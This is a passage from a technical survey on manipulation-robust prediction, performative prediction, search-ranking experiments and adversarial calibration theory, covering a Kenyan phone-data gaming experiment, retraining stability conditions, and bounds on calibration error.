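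Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people according to its prediction of a characteristic such as their income or intelligence test score. Using a phone differently for a week would hardly change either, so the experiment tested gaming, not improvement.

The first stage measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks participants received no incentive, which showed their usual behaviour. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, so the best response to a payment of β per action is to perform the action β/c more times, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making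 calls, so one cent per action would produce about 29 more texts a week but only two more calls. The average length of calls hardly changed.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

The ordinary rule was a linear formula α + βx, fitted to usual behaviour x by LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The robust rule instead minimised the average of

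$$\big(y_i - \alpha - \beta'(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2,$$

where y is the true characteristic, scaled to a payment, and C⁻¹β is the best response of a person whose costs are C. If everyone had the same costs, gaming would raise all scores equally, and a lower α would cancel it. Gaming does damage when it is uneven, because a skilled gamer then looks like a high earner. The robust rule therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change, since these are also the ones where people differ most. To predict income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and the robust rule deducted 0.11.

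In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants it judged to be high earners or to have some other characteristic. Some participants were told only the target characteristic, while others saw the whole formula and had a calculator to try it out. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars across all the characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
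|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour, no incentive | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's forecast if disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9% higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant over all the characteristics (p = 0.021) but not for income alone (p = 0.495). When nobody gamed, the robust rule's error was about 2% higher than the ordinary rule's.

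The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed for them, which favours cases where gaming matters. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so the predictions were weak to begin with.

Instead of running months of experiments, an institution could ask people to estimate the costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations where people were told the rule, one based on these estimates predicted income much better than the ordinary rule, but predicted intelligence almost no differently.

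### Hidden assets and borrowed children

Governments that can't observe incomes often judge who is poor by possessions and household size. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) cite research by Camacho and Conover on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for programme eligibility. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the National Health and Social Security budget. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding their assets or moving them elsewhere, and of families borrowing and lending children.

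They also cite an experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. All of this was gaming, because none of it made anyone poorer.

The Colombian case doesn't fit the usual model very well. In the model, each person responds alone, but a borrowed child changes the features of two households at once. If officials helped to alter the scores, how hard it was for a household to change its score might also have had little to do with how hard it was to change its circumstances.

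### Do people make the best response?

In the Kenyan experiment, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour among participants who saw the formula were in the direction it rewarded, although only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. Among participants who didn't see the formula, 61% of the estimated changes were in the opposite direction to the one it rewarded. Best response therefore described the direction of people's behaviour fairly well when they knew the formula, but poorly when they had to guess it.

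The model predicted the size of the damage less accurately. It forecast that disclosure would more than double the ordinary rule's error, but the actual increase was about a fifth of that forecast. Its forecast for the robust rule was close. An institution could have used the model to choose between the two rules, but would have greatly overestimated the danger of disclosing the ordinary one.

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that models should include biases known from psychology. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overrate small chances. A rule designed for perfectly rational people can therefore fail in two ways. In *over-defence*, it guards against gaming that doesn't happen. If applicants to the university felt the cost of raising their scores twice as strongly, they would raise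 them by only 0.1, and a cutoff of 0.7 would be too strict. In *under-defence*, people game more than the institution expected, perhaps because they overrate their chances.

Lv and colleagues' account of under-defence is less convincing. Their example is people who go further than they need to past the cutoff of a linear rule, but such a rule accepts everyone past the cutoff, so overshooting changes no decisions. The harm has to come from people who move when it would have been rational to stay where they were. They also use loss aversion to explain both why some people give up and why others overshoot, so the theory could account for either result unless someone measures the reference points.

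The Kenyan data allow a rough test of loss aversion, because some participants lost money for each call or text instead of earning it. Loss aversion would suggest a stronger response to these deductions than to payments, but Björkegren and colleagues found a weaker one. Few participants faced deductions, though, and nobody can send fewer than zero texts or easily stop other people from calling.

Differences in people's ability to game the rules seem to have mattered more. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences from their model, it predicted the disclosed rules' errors no better than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour. Assuming too much variation made the predictions even worse.

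## Predictions that change the population they describe

A prediction can change outcomes even when nobody is trying to influence the model, as when a navigation app sends many drivers to an emptier road and congests it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954. They showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, then some forecast will come true after publication. On a graph of outcome against forecast, a continuous curve that crosses the unit square from left to right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

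*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. It assumes that deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), which may be different for every model. A test set collected before a new model is deployed comes from the distribution that the old model produced, and the new model may change that distribution. Even with a million fresh test cases collected under the old model, the very narrow margin of error would apply only to the new model's performance on the old population.

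### Stable and optimal models

The loss that matters is the one after deployment, which Perdomo and colleagues call the *performative risk*:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on the data point z. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself, so that retraining on those data would return the same model.

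These can be different models, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The coin can stand for a borrower. Suppose a bank has risky applicants, 70% of whom would default if its forecasts had no effect, and safe applicants, 30% of whom would. The bank charges more interest when it forecasts a higher risk, and the extra interest makes default more likely. Each forecast raises or lowers the default rate by a fifth of the forecast's distance above or below 50%. The table gives the figures for risky applicants (those for safe applicants mirror them), with squared error as the loss.

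| Model | Forecast | Default rate after deployment | Loss on the stable model's data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70% | 74% | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.194 | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecasts are too extreme by more than six percentage points. But they push risky applicants towards default and safe ones away from it, and default is easier to predict when its probability is closer to 0% or 100%. If the bank compared the three models on data collected under the stable model, the optimal model would come last.

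### When retraining settles

Most developers deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The population's *sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The loss function's *strong convexity*, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best value. Its *smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or parameters change. If two deployed models are each retrained on the data that their deployment produces, the new models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. When that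 factor is below one, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to a single stable model.

For a model that predicts one number under squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity has to be below 1. Suppose the mean outcome is 10 + s times the prediction, and each retrained model predicts the previous mean. With s = 0.5 and a first prediction of 10, the next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The gap to 20 halves each time, and 20 is stable because predicting it produces a mean of 20. With s = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, and they grow without limit. A prediction of −50 would be stable, but retraining moves away from it from any other starting point. A higher prediction can also lower the mean outcome. With s = −1, retraining alternates between 10 and 0 forever, although 5 would be stable.

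Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weakly the population reacts. In some cases no stable model exists. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and otherwise they all take it and jam it. No forecast is then accurate, and retraining alternates between 0, which causes a jam, and 1, which prevents one. The 1954 argument doesn't apply because it requires a continuous response, and this response jumps at 50%.

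A mixture of models can be nearly stable even then. If the app chose at random each day between forecasts of 49% and 50%, half the days would have jams, and on the combined data no single forecast would do noticeably better. This mixture would give drivers almost no information, however. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method that finds nearly stable mixtures for convex losses, whether or not the retraining condition holds. The number of rounds required grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, so the method is practical for a model with ten parameters but not for one with a billion.

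### Accuracy that the model produces

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time if the bank charges them for a 10% risk, and 40% of the time if it charges them for a 40% risk. Both forecasts are stable and exactly right. A bank that began with the 40% forecast would see it confirmed every year, and nothing in its records would show that charging for a 10% risk would have prevented three-quarters of the defaults.

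The retraining condition rules out this case, because raising the forecast by 30 points here raises the default rate by 30 points, a sensitivity of at least 1. For weaker reactions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the coin example, this bound allows the two forecasts to differ by up to 40 points, and they actually differ by 8. "Optimal" refers only to the bank's loss function, so a model whose exaggerated forecasts make defaults predictable is optimal by that definition, even though risky borrowers would probably object to it.

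A deployed model can therefore achieve a low loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate by adding and subtracting the new model's loss on the data from the old model φ:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

When the bank replaces its stable model with the optimal one, its loss on existing data rises by 0.007, but steering the population lowers the loss by 0.011. Recommendation systems can also lower their loss by steering. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore shows it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, and the prediction looks more accurate than it was.

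A useful prediction may look less accurate than it was because people acted on it. Wisconsin schools use a system that warns staff about pupils who may drop out. If the warnings lead to effective help, fewer of those pupils will drop out than the system predicted, and some warnings will look like false alarms. High accuracy after deployment could mean that the help had no effect.

A model's accuracy can also rise because the users it serves badly leave. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies populations whose mix of groups depends on how accurate the model is for each group. Suppose a speech recogniser is right 90% of the time for one accent and 60% for another, and half its users have each accent. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If most speakers of the second accent stop using it, so that they make up only a tenth of users, overall accuracy rises to 87% even though the model hasn't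 changed.

### Populations with a memory

In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the data distribution depends only on the deployed model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next distribution depend on the current one as well, which makes retraining harder to stabilise. Suppose the mean outcome is 10 + 0.6 times the last mean + 0.6 times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last mean, so each new mean is 10 + 1.2 times the last one, and the predictions diverge. Without the dependence on the last mean, they would settle at 25. Brown and colleagues' condition for convergence is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. Under squared error, this requires the sensitivity ε to be below one half, whereas Perdomo and colleagues' condition requires it to be below one.

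A simulation based on 18,357 credit records modelled three groups that learn about a new rule at different speeds. One group responded to the current model, a second to the previous one and a third to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round, and 2.1% more when it waited for all three groups to catch up before retraining. The difference later disappeared. Waiting sometimes required fewer retrainings but always took more rounds.

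A slow response also makes early measurements misleading. In the case with s = 0.5, suppose a fifth of the remaining change happens in each period. If the mean is 10 when a developer introduces a forecast of 20, the mean moves to 12, then 13.6, and eventually to 20. A developer who measured after one period would find only a fifth of the full effect.

The text used to train language models is another population with a memory when it includes text from earlier models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof by Bertrand and others that such retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. If the share is too large, later models may lose parts of the original distribution, which is called *model collapse*. Suppose each model trains only on 1,000 sentences generated by the previous one, and each sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a certain phrase. There is a 37%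 chance that the sample doesn't contain the phrase, and then no later model can learn it. If some of the training text always comes from people, the phrase can return. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call collapse a hypothetical scenario. They also cite a result by Taori and Hashimoto that consistent calibration is enough to keep a simple version of the feedback loop stable.

### How far a search engine can steer clicks

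*Performative power* is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by switching to any action in a given set. *Performative Power* (2022) derives a lower bound on performative power in search advertising from an earlier study, in which an advert in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than in the second slot, an increase of 21%.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured by experiment how the arrangement of search results affects what users click. They started from the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of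 the top three results, hid adverts or shopping boxes, or combined these changes. From September 2023 to January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one position, a loss of 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two positions reduced its share by 27 percentage points. When demotion coincided with adverts and shopping boxes, the loss reached 66% of its clicks. That last figure is based on fewer than 2,000 clicks, divided among several arrangements, because only 3.2% of searches triggered a shopping box.

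Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the orderings as close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, its own data would confirm almost any of these orderings. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, which suggests that the original order reflected relevance.

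The researchers had approached the participants personally, and only about 600 searches were on Bing, where the effect seemed larger. The Commission's decision reports a similar loss for a two-position drop in Britain, which makes the main result more credible. The experiment measured only immediate clicks, though, so it can't show how users would respond to a permanently worse ranking.

### Learning the response by experiment

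The theory depends on D, which nobody knows. Brown and colleagues accept that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is, and they advise reading their theorems as conditional statements. Past records may not help either, because if a model always gives the same forecast to people with the same features, the institution can't use those records to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the features. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, recording the forecasts and varying them at random solves this problem when the forecasts affect only the outcome.

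This kind of experiment can add little prediction error. In the earlier case where s = 0.5 and retraining has settled at 20, the institution could randomly give half of the people a forecast of 19 and the other half 21. The groups' mean outcomes would differ by 2s. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, about 9,600 people in total are enough to estimate s to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. Each forecast is half a unit from its group's mean, which raises the squared error from 25 to 25.25, or by 1%. Forecasts of 18 and 22 would need a quarter as many people but add four times as much squared error per person.

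The calculation assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect another's outcome. That is reasonable for search results but not for traffic. A traffic app would have to vary its forecasts between whole cities or days, and 9,600 drivers in one city might count as a single observation. The experiment also measures the response only near a forecast of 20. To predict what a forecast of 40 would do, the institution has to assume how the response varies with the forecast, and if that assumption is wrong, more data won't remove the error.

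The people in the experiment may also respond differently from those the model will eventually serve. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that learns about future users from existing ones. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The paper proves error bounds that allow for this and finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

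An institution that doesn't want to assume a functional form for the population's response can search for the optimal model by deploying one model after another. Each deployment reveals a full data distribution, and the institution can score every other model on it. Suppose the current model has a loss of 0.10 and a candidate has a loss of 0.30 on the same data. If the sensitivity limit means that deploying the candidate could change its loss by at most 0.12, its loss would still be at least 0.18, so the institution can reject it without deploying it. Even so, the number of deployments needed in the worst case rises steeply with the number of parameters. Under the guarantee that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report, halving the average regret takes about eight times as many deployments with one parameter and 4,000 times as many with ten.

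Deploying bad models can also harm people or drive them away. The Commission had to stop its experiment on Bing after a week because users noticed the poorer results. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) proposes a more cautious search, which starts from a decision threshold known to be safe and lowers it in steps, collecting new data after each one. A lender moving from a threshold of 0.9 towards 0.5 in steps of at least 0.02 would need at most 20 deployments. The steps must be small enough to keep the risk within its limit and large enough to finish in the planned number of deployments. The largest safe step depends on how strongly people react and how much data each deployment provides. If no step size meets both requirements, the method keeps the safe threshold.

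## Calibrated forecasts when the outcomes are chosen by an adversary

Drivers who respond to a traffic forecast can make every possible forecast wrong. Forecasting theorists study a harder version of this problem, in which an adaptive adversary chooses each day's outcome. The adversary could toss a coin every day, so no forecaster can guarantee accuracy. A forecaster can still guarantee *calibration*, which means, for example, that it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of a 30% chance of rain.

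Let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p, and m(p) the number of those days on which it rained. The *calibration error* after T days is

$$\sum_p \big|\,m(p) - p\,n(p)\,\big|.$$

Suppose a forecaster says 30% on 60 days, of which 24 are rainy, and 80% on 40 days, of which 30 are rainy. The expected numbers of rainy days were 18 and 32, so the error is 6 + 2 = 8, or 0.08 per day. A forecasting method is calibrated if its error per day shrinks towards zero as the number of days T grows.

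### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low by more than 50 points, and every other forecast is too high by at least 50. Errors in opposite directions never occur at the same forecast value, so they can't cancel, and the total calibration error after T days is at least T/2. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) credits Oakes and Dawid with the 1985 result that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every sequence. Even an oblivious adversary, which must fix all the outcomes in advance, can exploit a deterministic method it knows, because it can work out the forecasts beforehand.

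In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever the outcomes are. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals had rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

One way to do this is to randomise between two neighbouring forecasts, where it has rained more often than predicted at the lower value and less often than predicted at the upper one. Suppose it has rained on 6 more days than expected when the forecast was 40%, and on 3 fewer than expected when it was 50%. The forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the value with twice the error gets half the chance. The sum of the squared errors is 36 + 9 = 45. It rises by an average of 0.69 if it rains and 0.62 if it stays dry, so the adversary gains almost nothing from its choice. But if the adversary could see the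 draw first, it would choose rain after 40% and dry weather after 50%, and the sum would rise by an average of 4.7.

### The minimax argument

Hart's own 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". It first supposes that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices. Each morning, the forecaster can then calculate the true probability of rain and announce the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to each day's error.

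The rest of the error comes from chance. Over n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by at most √n/2. The sum of these differences over all N forecast values is largest when the forecaster uses each value equally often, which gives √(NT)/2 in total, or √(N/T)/2 per day. If T = N³, the error per day from chance is also 1/(2N), so the whole error per day is at most 1/N on average.

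The last step removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. With a fixed number of days and N possible forecasts, each player has finitely many deterministic strategies, so von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies. It implies that if a player can always achieve some average result when they know the opponent's randomised strategy, they also have a single randomised strategy that achieves it against every opponent. Some randomised forecaster therefore has an expected error of at most 1/N per day against any rainmaker. With ten forecast values, the expected error is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, and with 100 values it is at most one percentage point after a million days.

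The rainmaker may know the forecaster's method and every past forecast and outcome. But *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) specifies that it can't see the current forecast before choosing the outcome. If it could, it would make it rain exactly when the randomly drawn forecast was below one half, and the error would again be at least T/2. The theorem therefore applies to weather, which doesn't respond to forecasts, but not to drivers who read a traffic forecast before choosing a road.

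Hart's proof also doesn't produce the strategy. A deterministic strategy has to specify a forecast after every possible weather record, and a 1,000-day game has about 2^1000 of them. Randomising between neighbouring values avoids this problem. Zhang (2026) reports in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* that methods of this general kind achieve the same rate.

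### How fast the error grows

Since N is the cube root of T, a daily error of 1/N adds up to T^(2/3) over T days. For more than twenty years, nobody could improve on this rate or prove that an adversary can force an error larger than √T. An error of √T arises by chance when the weather is a series of coin flips.

Suppose T days are split into T^(1/3) equal blocks, each with its own probability of rain. An honest forecaster, who announces the true probability each day, uses a different value in each block, and the chance errors add up to a calibration error of about T^(2/3). Qiao and Valiant (2020) point out in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* that a forecaster who announces the average of these probabilities every day has an error of only about √T, because all the days share one forecast value and chance errors in different blocks partly cancel. A lower bound on calibration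 error therefore has to cover forecasters who deliberately announce the wrong probability.

Qiao and Valiant's adversary makes past errors hard to repair. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 50%, the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, so further forecasts of 50% would add to the error. If the total error becomes large, the adversary makes every remaining day rainy, or every remaining day dry, which preserves at least half of that error. This strategy forces an error of order T^0.528.

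Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, improved both bounds by studying a board game that Qiao and Valiant invented, modified so that players can reuse cells. The board is a row of cells, each standing for a forecast value. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or minus sign in it. A plus means that it has rained too often on days when the forecaster announced that value. The forecaster can repair that error by announcing the value again on a day when rain is less likely than the value. The player who places the signs may therefore remove any plus to the right of the chosen cell and any minus to its left. Dagan and colleagues found a way to keep the number of remaining signs low, which gives a forecaster with an error slightly below T^(2/3). They also described an oblivious adversary that forces an error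 of T^0.54389.

They didn't calculate how far below T^(2/3) their method gets. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent, about 0.663. The table shows the bounds for a million days with all constant factors set to 1.

| Result | Growth of the error | Value for a million days |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, achievable | T^0.667 | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson, achievable | T^0.663 | 9,500 |
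| Dagan and colleagues, unavoidable | T^0.544 | 1,830 |
| Qiao and Valiant, unavoidable | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Coin flips, unavoidable | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The improved rate matters mainly because it shows that T^(2/3) isn't the best achievable. Dai and Fishelson's proof, like Hart's, doesn't give a practical algorithm. Zhang's algorithm also beats T^(2/3), but its running time grows like T^3.5.

### Distance from calibration

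Calibration error is very sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. If it rains on half of 100 days, saying 50% every day gives an error of zero. But if the forecaster adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, no two are equal, and the error rises to about 50. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead measuring how much the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated.

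The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the traffic app forecasts a 49% chance of a jam on 50 days that all have jams, and a 50% chance on another 50 days that have none. The calibration error is about 50. But raising the lower forecasts by one percentage point would make every forecast 50%, which matches the share of days with jams. The *distance from calibration* is therefore at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

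Because small changes in the forecasts now have little effect on the calibration error, the forecaster no longer has to randomise, even if the adversary sees the current forecast before choosing the outcome. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple algorithm that keeps records for an imaginary forecaster who sees the outcome before choosing between two values.

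The possible forecasts are 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. Each morning the algorithm searches the imaginary forecaster's records for two neighbouring values where it has rained at least as often as predicted at the lower value and at most as often as predicted at the upper one. Such a pair always exists, because it can't rain less than 0% or more than 100% of the time. The real forecaster announces either value. The algorithm then records the upper value for the imaginary forecaster if it rains and the lower value if it stays dry. The new outcome therefore offsets any existing error at the recorded value, so no value's error ever exceeds 1, and the imaginary forecaster's calibration error is at most m + 1.

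The real forecasts are within 1/m of the imaginary ones each day, or within T/m in total. Replacing each imaginary forecast with the actual frequency of rain at that value makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated and changes them by at most another m + 1. With m = √T, the distance from calibration is at most

$$\frac{T}{m} + m + 1 = 2\sqrt{T} + 1.$$

Over 10,000 days, the forecaster uses whole percentages, and its distance from calibration is at most 201, or about two percentage points per day. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, had already proved that a distance of order √T is possible over T days, but their forecaster has to solve a game that is too large to solve in practice.

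Coin flips don't force a distance of √T, because a forecaster can adjust each forecast slightly to make up for past luck. Ji and Gu's adversary prevents this by making rain more likely after it has rained more than predicted. To compensate, the forecaster has to forecast more than the true probability when it is already above 50%, and less when it is below 50%. High forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, and these errors don't cancel. If the excess of rain still reaches √T/3, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on. This proves that √T is the right rate, but the constants in the bounds are far apart, so for 10,000 days the smallest distance a forecaster can guarantee is only known to be between about 3 and 201.

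### Passing a test without knowing anything

If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated after any even number of days. A forecaster who notices the pattern and alternates between 100% and 0% is also perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are far more useful. The average squared error, or *Brier score*, distinguishes the two forecasters, because it is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second.

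A stricter pass-or-fail test wouldn't necessarily expose the ignorant forecaster. Suppose a test based on the forecasts and outcomes gives anyone who announces the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved in 2003 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can then also have at least a 95% chance of passing, on every possible sequence of outcomes. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe this as a generalisation of Hart's argument. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could pass by telling the truth, so by the minimax theorem some randomised strategy passes without that knowledge.

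A tester can escape this result by asking for more than a record of forecasts. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), the expert must provide a complete theory before any data arrive, giving a probability of rain after every possible history. The tester can then also examine the forecasts for histories that didn't occur. But few forecasters could write down such a theory. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) needs only the forecasts actually made, if the experts' theories treat the data as exchangeable. However, it can expose ignorance only with an infinite record.

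An ignorant forecaster is easier to expose when another forecaster is informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks calibration separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. In the alternating sequence, it always rains on days when one expert says 100% and the other says 50%, so the second expert fails. The tester could also offer a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) gives conditions under which informed experts accept such a contract and ignorant ones refuse it.

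Foster and Hart's "calibeating" uses another forecaster's information instead. Their method is calibrated and, in the long run, improves on any given forecaster's Brier score by at least the part due to poor calibration. If that forecaster said 80% before every rainy day and 20% before every dry one, its Brier score would be 0.04, all of it due to poor calibration, so the new forecasts' score would approach zero.

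### Calibration on many subgroups

Another remedy, called *multicalibration*, is to require calibration on many groups of cases at once. If the groups include odd days and even days, the constant forecast of 50% fails on both. The tester must choose the groups in advance, because otherwise the tester could pick the set of all rainy days, on which no forecast below 100% is calibrated.

The error grows slowly with the number of groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, even against an adversary, existing methods achieve an error over T rounds of about T^(2/3) times the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. For 1,000 groups, that square root is about 2.6.

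The paper also proves that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate, even with only three groups, if membership can depend on the forecast. In its example, the forecaster knows each day's true probability of rain. The three groups are the days when the forecast is well above that probability, well below it, and close to it. A forecaster who moves far from the true probability to offset past errors has a large error in one of the first two groups, while one who stays close to it accumulates random error in the third. Multicalibration is therefore harder than ordinary calibration, where a forecaster can achieve a better rate than T^(2/3) by making some deliberately wrong forecasts.

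If there are only a few groups and they don't depend on the forecast, the forecaster can run a separate copy of a calibrated method for each combination of groups. This keeps the ordinary rate, but ten overlapping groups could require 1,024 copies.

### Guarantees for people who act on forecasts

Some people need less than full calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 40% on half of the days and 80% on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the days in each half. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30% still makes the right choice every day. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) defines *decision calibration* as requiring only that forecasts be right on average over the days on which they lead to the same action. This person takes an umbrella every day, and the average forecast of 60% matches how often it rains. But someone who cancels picnics when the chance is above 70%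 would cancel half of them, even though the chance of rain on those days is only 60%.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that when forecasts satisfy decision calibration, acting as if they were true gives the best worst-case result. The forecaster has to know which decisions people face, but can serve many decisions at once. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) describes an existing method that can keep forecasts nearly unbiased on any chosen list of conditions, with a bias that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

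A forecaster who doesn't know the users can aim for low regret for all of them. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that limits the regret of everyone who trusts the forecasts to at most order √T, compared with the best single action for the whole period. But this comparison is weak. In the alternating sequence, a forecaster who always says 50% meets the guarantee, because no single action does better than acting on that forecast.

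Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a stricter comparison, *swap regret*, which measures how much people could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as leaving the umbrella at home on every day they took it. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who acts on them has any swap regret. The constant forecast of 50% still passes this test, because people who hear the same forecast every day cannot tell the rainy days from the dry ones.

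### Measures that do not reward misreporting

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities may still get a better calibration score by lying. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which weather comes in three-day blocks. A coin flip decides whether it rains on the first day, the second day is always dry and the third is always rainy. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 1,000 blocks, random variation in the coin flips gives this forecaster an average calibration error of about 13.

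A dishonest forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the first day is rainy, this forecaster says 50% again on the second day, which is certain to be dry. If the first day is dry, the forecaster says 50% on the third day, which is certain to be rainy. Each block then has one rainy and one dry day with a forecast of 50%, so the calibration error is zero. But the average squared error is twice that of the honest forecasts.

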